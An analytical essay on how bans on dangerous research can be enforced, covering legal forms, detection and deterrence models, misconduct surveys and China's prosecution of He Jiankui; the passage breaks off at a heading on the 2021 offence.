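# Enforcing Bans on High-Risk Research: Detection, Verification and Deterrence

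## What a ban on research is and how it can be enforced

A research ban forbids a kind of research outright, whether by criminal law, licence condition, funding condition or treaty. Most government rules on research instead concern how scientists work, such as how they treat patients and animals, where they keep dangerous materials and who may enter the laboratory. Governments usually ban research because its results, or an accident during the work, could do great harm. Some bans rest instead on the view that the work is wrong in itself, as with certain uses of human embryos. Most existing bans concern biology or weapons, and there are now proposals for bans in artificial intelligence.

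Enforcement is difficult partly because forbidden and permitted research can look alike. *Dual-Use Threats*, Harris's survey of controls on biology (c. 2016), points out that the equipment used to study how a pathogen causes disease can also help to make it more dangerous. Microbes multiply, so an inspector who takes an inventory of a laboratory today learns little about what it could hold next month. Legislators also want to control knowledge, which scientists exchange in conversation and by email as well as in journals.

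### Four legal forms

A criminal prohibition binds everyone in the territory, including private clinics and state universities, regardless of who funds the work. China adopted one after a scientist there produced gene-edited babies. However, criminal law does not usually apply to research moved abroad, and police rarely have a reason to visit a laboratory until somebody complains.

Under a licensing regime, an activity is unlawful unless an authority has approved the people, the place and the purpose. Britain controls embryo research this way, and the United States requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens to register. This helps enforcement because applicants hand over their names, addresses and plans. Anyone who does the work without applying is breaking the law, but the authority has no file on them. Licensing is also national. Brickley's *Science police needed?* reported a proposal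 by John Steinbruner, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, for an international body that would authorise potentially dangerous biomedical research in advance. Scientists tended to react badly to it.

A ban imposed as a funding condition binds only those who accept the funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could cause significant harm to society. An institution that accepts federal life-sciences money must also look for such work among its privately funded projects and report it every year, but the prohibition covers only its federally funded work. The policy places no duty on a company that takes no federal money, though it encourages such companies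 to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would require new legislation.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for which they have no peaceful justification. The promise covers development but does not mention research, so governments can disagree about when a laboratory study counts as development. The treaty binds only the states that join it. When Harris wrote, Egypt and Syria had signed without ratifying, and Israel had done neither. Nor does it bind private individuals unless their government has written it into national law. The UN Security Council tried to close that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to pass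 and enforce laws against the spread of such weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. By December 2014, 173 states had reported on their progress, but most of the measures they listed concerned nuclear or chemical weapons.

The forms overlap, and one can apply where another does not. For example, the 2026 funding policy leaves the statutory rules on listed pathogens in force, so a private laboratory not subject to the funding condition may still have to register some of the organisms it holds.

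### Who breaks a ban, and what they leave behind

A lone researcher or small team buys little and employs few people, so officials can see little from outside. The evidence is more likely to come from colleagues, any patients or volunteers, and whatever approvals the researcher had to obtain. A lone violator also has a motive to disclose the work eventually, because scientists get no credit for discoveries that nobody hears about.

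When a known institution breaks its terms, the authority already knows where to find it. The institution also leaves records, such as grant applications, safety committee minutes, purchase orders, and attestations, which are signed statements that the work complies with a rule. Inspectors look for mismatches between these records and the work in the laboratory. If the experiment itself is hard to judge, officials can still punish a false attestation.

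A state programme is the largest of the three and should be the easiest to see, with its buildings, budgets and staff. But the state also controls the police and the archives, and it can place a covert project (forbidden work deliberately hidden from the responsible authority) inside lawful institutes. How visible a programme is depends heavily on the technology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 background paper for the US Congress, compared the traces, or "signatures", of nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Production of nuclear material left the most. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without acknowledged nuclear weapons may not handle nuclear material at sites closed to international inspectors, so such a site would probably indicate a weapons programme. Chemical weapons plants were harder to identify,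 since much of their equipment is also used to make pesticides and medicines. For biology, the paper found no signature that clearly distinguished research on offensive agents from research on vaccines.

That is why the Office of Technology Assessment put particular weight on agents, defectors and whistle-blowers in biology. The largest case supports this, since Soviet scientists who defected revealed their country's secret biological weapons programme.

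### Inputs, conduct and outputs

An authority can look for violations in a project's inputs, conduct and outputs. The inputs are the materials, equipment, money and skilled people that the work needs. Evidence of conduct can come from the sites, the records and colleagues who see the work. The outputs are publications, products and accidents.

Monitoring inputs works best where one of them is scarce. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium was the greatest single obstacle to a nuclear weapon, and even a modest programme to make it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Biology has no input that is comparably hard to obtain. In 1992 the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, agreed to control 53 pathogens, ten toxins and seven types of equipment, and it has lengthened the lists since. Harris describes how, over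 the same period, the relevant machines spread to universities, companies and amateur laboratories in many countries, so an order for one is now weak evidence of banned research.

What researchers do in the lab is the most direct evidence, but someone has to be there to see it. Inspectors need a legal right to enter and a reason to choose one building over another. Colleagues are already there and understand what they see, but reporting a superior can end their careers.

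Research outputs, such as publications, are often the easiest evidence to observe, but they usually appear last. Experts still considered monitoring them when they examined possible checks for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992 and 1993. Their first session identified 21 potential measures, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (1993), and the group's own report, in the United Nations archive, includes the monitoring of scientific publications alongside data on transfers of materials. If the knowledge itself is dangerous, however, publishing a journal article completes the harm as it reveals the violation. American officials have little power to intervene at that point. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, cite a federal advisory board's finding that the government cannot order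 cuts to a paper that it neither owns nor controls.

No single point of observation is enough to catch a determined state. For chemical weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment argued for an interlocking system of declarations, inspections and data analysis, reasoning that a violator who faces only one check can put all their effort into defeating it.

### Detection, verification and deterrence

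Detection means finding out, by any means including luck, that forbidden work has taken place or is under way. Verification means systematically gathering enough evidence to be justifiably confident that another party is keeping a rule. Inspectors can check declared activity (work that a government or laboratory has reported to them) very thoroughly and still learn nothing about undeclared activity elsewhere. In 1993 international nuclear inspectors could offer high confidence that states had not diverted significant quantities of material from the reactors under inspection. Yet outside governments had missed a large part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments are a much smaller example of the same problem.

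The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Its members spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Suspicions of a violation therefore have to rest on intelligence and on insiders who disclose what they know.

Any method of detection will sometimes signal a violation where there is none. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment took some comfort from the small number of legitimate facilities that inspectors would have to distinguish from illegitimate ones, but the spread of biotechnology has since removed most of that comfort. A signal that picks out one laboratory in ten is useful when there are thirty laboratories, because inspectors have only three to check, but it is close to useless when there are thousands and it picks out hundreds.

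Deterrence means discouraging people from breaking a rule by making them expect to be caught and punished. It depends on how likely violators are to be caught and punished (certainty) and how heavy the punishment is (severity). It also depends on who makes the decision. A university biologist may weigh the risk of losing a grant or a licence. A scientist in a secret state programme works under orders and may well be punished by the state for refusing them, so any deterrent has to reach the officials who give the orders.

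### Why the definition has to be precise

A research ban works only if people can tell whether a given experiment is forbidden. Arizona once made it a felony to use tissue from an aborted fetus for medical "experimentation" or "investigation", with an exception for "routine" pathological examinations. Offenders faced a year and a half in prison and fines of up to $150,000. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down as unconstitutionally vague in *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2001). The law did not define "experimentation", "investigation" or "routine". Doctors and experts explained that there is no fixed point at which an experiment becomes accepted treatment, and one expert considered nearly every therapeutic procedure experimental to some extent. One of the doctors had been the target of a possible criminal investigation over a drug study, and even after the state dropped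 its subpoenas, he did not know how to interpret the law.

The judges worried about enforcers as much as about doctors, because the law's wording gave police, prosecutors and juries no standard for deciding what it prohibited. Three other federal circuits had already rejected similar laws. In an amended opinion, the Ninth Circuit held that courts may strike down a criminal law for vagueness even if it could conceivably have some valid application. In 2016, Arizona's legislature passed a new law meant to make the ruling obsolete, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

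American courts do not require perfect definitions. An Indiana law against acquiring, receiving or transferring fetal tissue later survived a vagueness challenge on appeal, because ordinary people understand those verbs and state courts can settle the doubtful cases. Such a ban is also easier to verify than Arizona's, since an outsider can see whether a laboratory has acquired tissue, while whether a procedure counts as an experiment depends on what the doctor had in mind and on the state of medicine that year.

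Drafters have to trade ease of enforcement against coverage. A list of forbidden organisms is easy to apply, since an inspector can compare it with the labels in a freezer, but it misses whatever nobody thought to list. The US Government chose in 2026 to move from a list-based approach to one based on risk. Reviewers must now ask whether scientists with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and whether the consequences could be significant. This test covers far more research, but two competent reviewers may well disagree about the same proposal. The two restrictions proposed for AI differ in a similar way. One would limit the training of large systems, where the amount of computing can be measured. The other would forbid research that advances the most capable systems, which probably requires judging what the researchers are trying to learn.

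### The case against forbidding science by law

Some legal scholars doubt that statutes can do this job except in extreme cases. They see problems with definitions beyond the Arizona example. After Dolly the cloned sheep was born, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, which used at least 14 different definitions. The wording proposed in five states appeared to outlaw identical twins but not the technique that had produced Dolly.

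They also argue that scientists in a strict country can take posts in a lenient one, as some stem-cell researchers did, and that international agreement to stop this is hard to reach. Every government on record at the United Nations opposed cloning to produce children, but the attempt at a ban failed because governments disagreed over whether to include cloning for medical research. Even within one country, they add, officials have only limited ability to verify what a private laboratory is doing.

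Another objection to bans is that nobody can predict where research will lead. Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus, which no rule about intentions would have caught. A ban can also block work that would have led to a vaccine. Laws are also slow to change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, and it did not update the statute until 1996, decades after the rule was known to be scientifically out of date. Finally, legislators respond to headlines and lobbies, so what they ban may have little to do with what is dangerous.

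We can check these claims about how bans fail against the record of enforcement. If migration is the main weakness, violators should be found working abroad more often than in secret at home. If imprecise wording is the main weakness, cases should fail because of disputes over what the words mean, rather than for lack of evidence.

The same critics would rely more on professional codes, peer pressure and voluntary limits on publication. They point out that a damaged reputation follows a scientist across borders. Evans and colleagues doubt that voluntary limits on publication would work, because scientists and editors often lack the security expertise or classified information to judge the risk, and careers and profits depend on publishing. In 2005, after the journal *Science* had accepted a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, a US advisory board voted unanimously in favor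 of publishing it. The journal's editor said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

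## How likely detection must be for a penalty to deter

Suppose a researcher is considering a forbidden experiment. If nobody finds out, the researcher gains B, which might be a discovery, a patent or a lead over rivals. If the authority finds out and imposes a punishment, the researcher loses S, which includes damage to their career as well as any fine or prison term. Let p be the chance of being caught and punished. The expected gain from breaking the ban is (1 − p)B − pS, so the researcher expects to lose by breaking it when p is above B/(B + S).

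If B is 1 and S is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The authority could miss nine violators in ten and a researcher would still expect to lose by running the experiment. Doubling S to 20 lowers the threshold to about 5%. If S stays at 10 but the discovery would make the researcher famous, so that B is also 10, the threshold rises and the authority has to catch half of all violators.

This simplifies an argument about crime in general from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect it to benefit them more than other uses of their time. In his version, offenders keep the gain even if convicted, so conviction leaves them with a net loss of the penalty minus the gain. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, the threshold becomes 10% instead of 9%. His version may suit research better,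 because scientists still know their results even if a court confiscates a clinic's profits.

Becker also pointed out that catching people is expensive because it takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs the public almost nothing. If offenders cared only about the expected penalty, a government could save money by catching hardly anyone and punishing those few very heavily. Evidence on ordinary crime suggests that this approach would not work well, though it would be convenient for research bans because hidden laboratory work is hard to find and a legislature can lengthen a prison sentence with a single vote.

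### Certainty and severity in the evidence on crime

In *Deterrence*, a chapter that builds on his 2013 review of the research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. Of the five studies of imprisonment he singles out as convincing, three found no deterrent effect. In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending at age 18, when young people move to the adult courts and face much harsher penalties. They found a decline too small to distinguish from zero. Using a national survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the age at which they would be tried as adults estimated their risk of jail for car theft to be 5.2 percentage points higher, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

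The other two studies did find an effect. Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence with similar people who had only one such conviction, and found arrest rates about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence. In a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, the imminent threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. Nagin infers that the first weeks or months of a sentence deter, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters little more.

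The results for policing are more consistent. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls to the police about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary's 2017 review of the economics research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2025) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

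Severity still matters to some extent. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving discusses a study of Italian prisoners who were released early under a pardon and would have to serve the rest of their sentence if they reoffended. Each 10% increase in the time left to serve was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. However, prisoners with more time left had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, which alone could explain why they committed fewer crimes. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) makes the broader criticism that most research neglects how certainty, severity and speed interact. The formula contains one such interaction, because if S is zero, no chance of detection below 100% makes the violation an expected loss.

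In Becker's model, people who respond more to a 10% rise in the chance of conviction than to a 10% rise in the penalty must enjoy risk, because both changes raise the expected penalty by the same amount. Nagin offers a more ordinary explanation for the stronger response to conviction risk. People can lose friends, work and standing because of an arrest alone, whatever sentence the court later passes.

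### Scientists with careers to lose

If this explanation is right, certainty should matter at least as much for scientists. An investigation can drive away funders and collaborators before anyone has proved anything. S may therefore already be large. If it is, adding several years to the maximum sentence would probably change few decisions.

However, Nagin's strongest evidence may apply less well to banned research, because it concerns police whom potential offenders can see. He thinks officers deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops a crime from happening, and he doubts that better investigation afterwards raises the risk of arrest much. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Banned research is more like fraud, because it happens indoors, among people with a legitimate reason to be there,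 and usually no victim calls for help. The nearest equivalent to a police patrol is probably a colleague or safety officer who walks through the laboratory.

The threat of losing a career is also a weak deterrent for someone who expects to lose it anyway. The paper *Criminalization of scientific misconduct* recounts Redman and Caplan's argument that junior researchers will not be deterred if the worst penalty for fraud is no worse than what routinely happens to people who fail to publish in leading journals. In the formula, S is then close to zero. If B is 1 and S is 0.25, the authority would have to catch 80% of violators. Prison would raise S, which is the best argument for criminal penalties here. It would do less to stop a scientist who believes that the forbidden experiment will save lives, because that belief raises B.

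Finally, researchers act on their own estimate of the chance of detection. If they have never heard of anyone being caught, they may put it near zero, whatever the true figure is.

### What random inspections find

Suppose a country has 200 registered laboratories, one of them is doing forbidden work, and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. The violator has a 10% chance of a visit in any one year. Its chance of escaping a visit for five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so its chance of at least one visit is about 41%.

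With B at 1 and S at 10, a 10% annual chance of a visit just clears the 9% threshold, but only if every visit to a violator ends in punishment. If inspectors recognise the forbidden work on half their visits and prosecutors can prove half of those cases, the chance of punishment falls to 2.5% a year, and S would have to be 39 times B to deter a one-year project. Longer projects are easier to deter, since a 2.5% annual chance adds up to about 12% over five years. A three-month experiment may be over before any inspector is due. Random visits also never reach laboratories that did not register.

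Better information can raise the chance of visiting a violator more than extra visits can. If a tip narrows the search to 40 laboratories that include the violator, the yearly chance that one of the same 20 visits reaches the violator rises from 10% to 50%. The chance of at least one such visit over five years is 97%.

The difficulty with screening for violators is false alarms. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 researchers, perhaps by searching their purchases and publications, and 10 of them are violators. A screen with a sensitivity of 90% would flag nine of the ten. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent researchers. More than 90% of the roughly 109 people flagged would be innocent, so the authority could not treat a flag as proof.

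A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, applying it to the 109 names would leave about eight violators and one innocent person. But the errors may well be related. For example, a vaccine researcher's legitimate work may make both their equipment purchases and their papers look suspicious.

False alarms waste investigators' time and can also weaken deterrence, because following the rule then gives researchers less protection from the penalty. If compliant researchers still run a 5% risk of losing S, the threshold in the example rises from 9% to almost 14%.

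### The inspection game

The calculations above treat p as fixed. In reality, inspectors decide how often to visit partly according to how much cheating they expect. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, therefore analysed crime as a game between criminals and the police, in which each side responds to the other. In the simple version that Rauhut sets out, the inspector gains by catching a violator and loses by making a visit that finds nothing. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a visit always exposes a violation:

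| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher violates | Researcher −10, inspector +4 | Researcher +1, inspector 0 |
| Researcher complies | Researcher 0, inspector −1 | Researcher 0, inspector 0 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If researchers always complied, the inspector would stop visiting, and researchers would then do better by violating. If they always violated, the inspector would always visit, and they would do better by complying. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that give the other side no reason to change. The inspector visits 1/11 of the time, the same 9% threshold as before. Researchers violate one time in five, because at that rate the inspector's expected gain from catching them (4 × 1/5) equals the expected loss from wasted visits (1 × 4/5).

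If the researcher's penalty doubles to 20, researchers would comply at the old visiting rate, so the inspector can cut back, and the rate falls to 1/21, or about 5%. The violation rate stays at one in five because it depends only on the inspector's gains and losses. This is Tsebelis's surprising result, that heavier penalties may reduce inspections without reducing violations. In this game, violations fall if the inspector loses less from a fruitless visit or gains more from finding a violation. Halving the loss from a fruitless visit would cut the violation rate to 11%.

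The result fails if the inspector can commit to a schedule. Suppose the legislature pays for visits to 10% of laboratories each year, chosen by lot, and forbids the inspectorate to skip any. Researchers know that 10% is above the threshold, so they comply, and the visits continue even though they find nothing. A heavier penalty now helps, because with S at 20, visiting 5% of laboratories is enough. This solution is politically fragile, because after several years of clean reports a budget committee may conclude that the inspections waste money and cut them, which brings back the original game.

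Other critics dispute the game's payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies and concluded that severity may affect offending. For research bans, the game's useful lesson is narrower than Tsebelis's title. A government that raises the maximum sentence should check whether its inspectors then do less.

### A field experiment on inspections

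Inspectorates rarely choose their targets at random, so it is hard to tell whether their visits change behaviour or respond to it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, avoided this problem by working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and also assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

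In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But they increased their compliance only slightly. The experiment had raised inspections to the minimum that the rules already required, so the regulator had evidently been inspecting less often than it was supposed to. A government that wants the benefits of commitment has to carry out the inspections its regulations require.

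Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections had little effect because they went to the wrong plants. They report that the regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Using a statistical model based on the experiment, they estimated that the visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Even so, the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

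The regulator also punished selectively. Duflo and colleagues estimated from records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. An ordinary violator could expect more visits but not to pay much more, so the experiment raised the chance of inspection much more than it raised p.

The study gives good evidence about factories whose regulator has limited information and is reluctant to impose costly penalties, but only indirect evidence about banned research. Detection was easier in Gujarat in one respect, because the regulator knew where the plants were and inspectors could measure what came out of a chimney. A laboratory can stop a forbidden experiment and leave little to measure. On the other hand, a factory may save money every day by polluting, while many scientists would gain nothing from the forbidden work and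 need little deterring. The finding most likely to carry over is that inspections achieve more when inspectors have some idea where to look than when the same number are made at random.

Some research rules rely on audited attestations instead of visits, but there is little direct evidence on what makes researchers sign them honestly. The closest parallel may be a survey of students, *Students’ intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment*. Students who thought that the university would detect undeclared use had more favourable attitudes to declaring it. In the full statistical model, expecting severe punishment was associated with less favourable attitudes, although the simple correlations were in the opposite direction. The survey measured intentions, so it cannot show what the students would do, and it is even weaker evidence of what laboratory directors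 would sign.

### What scientists admit to

Some scientists break rules even though they have careers to lose. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys on research fraud, most of them from the United States. About 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%), and about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had done so. The 2% figure is probably too low, because people are reluctant to confess even anonymously. The 14% figure may overstate how many scientists cheat, since several people can report the same case. In one group of biomedical trainees, 4.9% said they had modified results, while 81% said they would be willing to select, omit or fabricate data to win a grant or publish a paper.

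Official findings of fraud are far rarer. Fanelli cites counts of confirmed American cases that work out at one scientist in 10,000 or one in 100,000. If 2% have cheated and one in 10,000 has a confirmed case, the authorities have caught roughly one cheat in 200. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and kinds of misconduct. If it is approximately right, the penalty would have to be about 200 times the gain to deter on its own. Yet most scientists do not admit to fabricating data, which suggests that something other than fear of punishment restrains them.

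Colleagues often know about misconduct but do nothing. Fanelli found that somebody took action in only about half of the alleged cases. In a survey of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, respondents had reported 24% of the suspected misconduct they described, which included plagiarism, and somebody else had reported 33%. Routine checks find more misconduct than waiting for complaints does. The US Food and Drug Administration audited clinical studies between 1977 and 1990 and judged 2% of the investigators guilty of serious misconduct. That is hundreds of times the rate of confirmed cases among all scientists, although clinical investigators may differ from other scientists and their records are unusually easy to audit.

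A newer and larger survey found higher rates. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) estimated from the answers of 6,813 academics in the Netherlands that 8.3% had fabricated or falsified research at least once in the previous three years. The fraud questions used a randomised response method, in which a single answer doesn't reveal what that person did but researchers can still estimate the overall rate. The response rate was only about 21% at the institutions where the researchers could calculate it, so the people who answered may not be typical.

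Gopalakrishna and colleagues also asked respondents how likely others were to detect questionable practices. A one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived chance of detection by reviewers was associated with 38% lower odds of fraud. There was no clear association for detection by collaborators, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The result for reviewers is consistent with the idea that a higher chance of detection deters fraud, but the survey cannot establish this, because people who have got away with fraud may have learned that reviewers miss things.

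None of these surveys measures how many scientists would carry out a banned experiment. One person with a computer can fake data, and the resulting paper is meant to look like any other. A banned experiment may need materials, equipment and assistants, and publishing it openly can reveal the violation. These differences should make banned research rarer and easier to notice. The surveys still undermine the assumptions that a scientific career is enough to keep people honest and that colleagues who know about a violation will report it.

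### Counting the violations that remain

Becker did not think that governments should try to prevent every crime. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted", and answered that enforcement should increase only until further increases would cost society more than the crimes they prevent. This is sensible for most crimes. If a tax authority cuts evasion by 90%, for example, the remaining 10% is a tolerable loss.

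The same percentage reduction in violations can be a failure when a single violation could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 laboratories would carry out a dangerous experiment if it were legal, and that each one that did so would have an independent 1% chance of starting a disaster. Without a ban, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A ban that deters 90 of the laboratories still leaves a chance of almost 10%, and the ban has to deter 99 to bring it down to 1%. Becker's own method supports much stricter enforcement here, because the harm from each additional offence is so large. We can also learn little about safety from an estimate of how far criminal penalties would cut AI research until we know what the remaining researchers could still do.

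Those who remain of the original 100 probably differ from those who were deterred. Deterrence works first on people with little to gain and much to lose. It leaves those who expect the largest rewards, believe nobody will find them, or have a government protecting them. Some may be more careful than average, but they also have the strongest reasons to work in secret, where nobody else checks their safety precautions.

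The timing of detection also matters. A thief caught a year later can still return the money, but punishment after a pathogen has escaped does not help the people already infected. For such research, an authority should therefore count a violation as detected only if it is discovered early enough to stop. In the example of 200 laboratories and 20 random visits a year, a violator whose project takes five years has a 59% chance of finishing it before any inspector arrives.

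## Gene-edited babies in China and the criminal law that followed

In November 2018 the Shenzhen biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. Using a gene-editing tool called CRISPR, he had tried to disable a gene that HIV relies on to infect cells. The twins could pass the change on to their own children, which is one reason why many countries forbid such births. A 2020 study of 96 countries found that 70 had clear policies against them and none allowed them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025).

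### The rules in 2018

China already had rules against what He Jiankui did, which the Library of Congress summarised in *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018). Ethics guidelines from 2003 let scientists edit human embryos and keep them in the laboratory for up to 14 days, but not implant them in a person or an animal. Measures from 2001 allowed only government-approved clinics to offer assisted reproduction and barred them from genetically manipulating embryos for that purpose. A 2016 rule required an ethics committee to review any biomedical research on people.

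In 2017 the penalties were slight. The 2003 guidelines set none. Under the 2001 measures, officials could fine a medical institution up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) and discipline the people responsible. The measures also mentioned criminal prosecution, but the Criminal Law had no offence that plainly applied.

Enforcement may have been weak too. Sixth Tone's commentary *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* points out that officials do not always apply ministry guidelines evenly, especially in regions with more freedom to pursue economic goals. Shenzhen also had a stake in He's success. A programme to attract researchers back to China had reportedly given him $6 million in startup funding, according to Cohen's (2019) investigation for *Science*, *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*.

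### Twenty months from first violation to discovery

Investigators from Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui started the project in June 2016 and, from March 2017, used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). Most of the other dates come from Cohen.

| Date | Step | Time until exposure |
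|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | He assembles a team | 29 months |
| 7 March 2017 | He submits an ethics application to a Shenzhen hospital; recruitment starts that month | Over 20 months |
| 10 June 2017 | First meeting to obtain couples' consent | 17 months |
| By January 2018 | First transfer of an edited embryo fails | About 10 months or more |
| April 2018 | He tells colleagues that a woman is pregnant | 7 months |
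| October 2018 | Birth of the twins | About 1 month |
| 26 November 2018 | A journalist reveals the project | None |

To prevent the twins' birth, someone would have had to discover and stop the project within about a year of the first forged papers.

The ethics application carried the signatures of seven committee members, but after the scandal broke, the hospital said that its committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected forgery. Cohen noted that the authorities had released no proof of this, and that the committee's chairman had once been a director of He's company. Even a genuine approval would therefore have been a poor safeguard. The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reported the court's finding that the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing. So the clinic staff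 best placed to notice a breach could not report it.

The university said it had known nothing, and told Research Professional News that He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. But the first consent meeting had taken place at the university eight months before his leave began.

He Jiankui had always intended to reveal the births himself. With his publicist, he planned to publish a scientific paper and give the Associated Press an exclusive a month or two after an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. But he had also posted descriptions of the project in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials, where Chinese officials could have read them as easily as a journalist could. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found them and published the story the day before the summit began, only a few weeks earlier than He Jiankui had planned. On 29 November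 the government ordered the team to stop work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

### Sixty people who knew or suspected

Ryan Ferrell, the publicist, counted about 60 outsiders who knew of or suspected the experiment before the news broke. Cohen reported that two of them, Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate in Texas, and Yu Jun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat in on the first consent meeting. Yu said that he and Deem had been chatting and that he did not know about the plan to implant edited embryos. Deem's lawyers said that Deem had not met anyone whose embryos He edited. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford University, said he had advised against the experiment and then urged He to go through the proper ethical channels. When Quake heard about the pregnancy in April 2018,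 he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, warned that the experiment risked the child's health and asked not to be "kept in the loop".

Two others at Stanford tried harder to stop him. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a children's cancer doctor, spent at least half an hour telling He why the experiment was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him. William Hurlbut, a bioethicist, admonished him during the same visit. Neither knew the trial was already well under way.

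Cohen does not mention anyone in this group alerting a Chinese authority. A warning from Stanford in January might have reached officials before the twins' mother became pregnant. A warning in April could probably still have prevented the birth of a third edited child, from a second pregnancy. That pregnancy probably came to term in the summer of 2019, according to MIT Technology Review.

Hurlbut explained the silence by saying that "people weren't clear what to do". The Americans had no obvious Chinese office to contact, and Porteus had heard from He that an ethics panel had approved the work. Most of them also faced few consequences for staying silent. Stanford later cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without releasing details of its review, although Rice University was still investigating Deem in 2019. If each of the 60 had had an independent 5% chance of reporting the project, the chance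 of at least one report would have been 95%. But some learned of it late, others only suspected it, and each may have assumed that somebody else would act. The case suggests that enforcing a ban cannot depend on colleagues to report violations unless they know whom to tell and have some reason to do it.

Some people doubt that the authorities were unaware of the work. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, argued that a state with China's powers of surveillance must have known, especially since He was not very secretive. Cohen also obtained a text message in which He said he had discussed the timing of the announcement with "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He identified this as a deputy mayor of Nanshan, the Shenzhen district whose court later tried the case. The official did not respond to requests for comment. If officials knew, better detection would not have helped, but no public evidence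 settles whether they did.

### Conviction for practising medicine without a licence

On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of illegal medical practice. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000), 100 times the maximum fine for a clinic under the 2001 measures. Zhang received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin received 18 months, suspended for two years, and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The court heard the case in private, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019), and all three men pleaded guilty.

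The government also banned them from working in human reproductive technology for life and from applying for research funding. A draft paper on the experiment listed ten authors, but only He, Zhang and Qin had faced penalties when Scientific American published *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* shortly after the verdict.

Many Chinese legal experts thought the court had stretched the law. According to Sixth Tone, the offence did not mention gene editing, and prosecutors had mostly used it against people who provided dangerous medical procedures. The experts questioned whether editing an embryo was a medical service, and whether risks that were still largely theoretical counted as "serious consequences". The conviction also relied on none of the three being a qualified doctor, so a licensed fertility specialist who did the same thing might have had a defence.

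### The offence added in 2021

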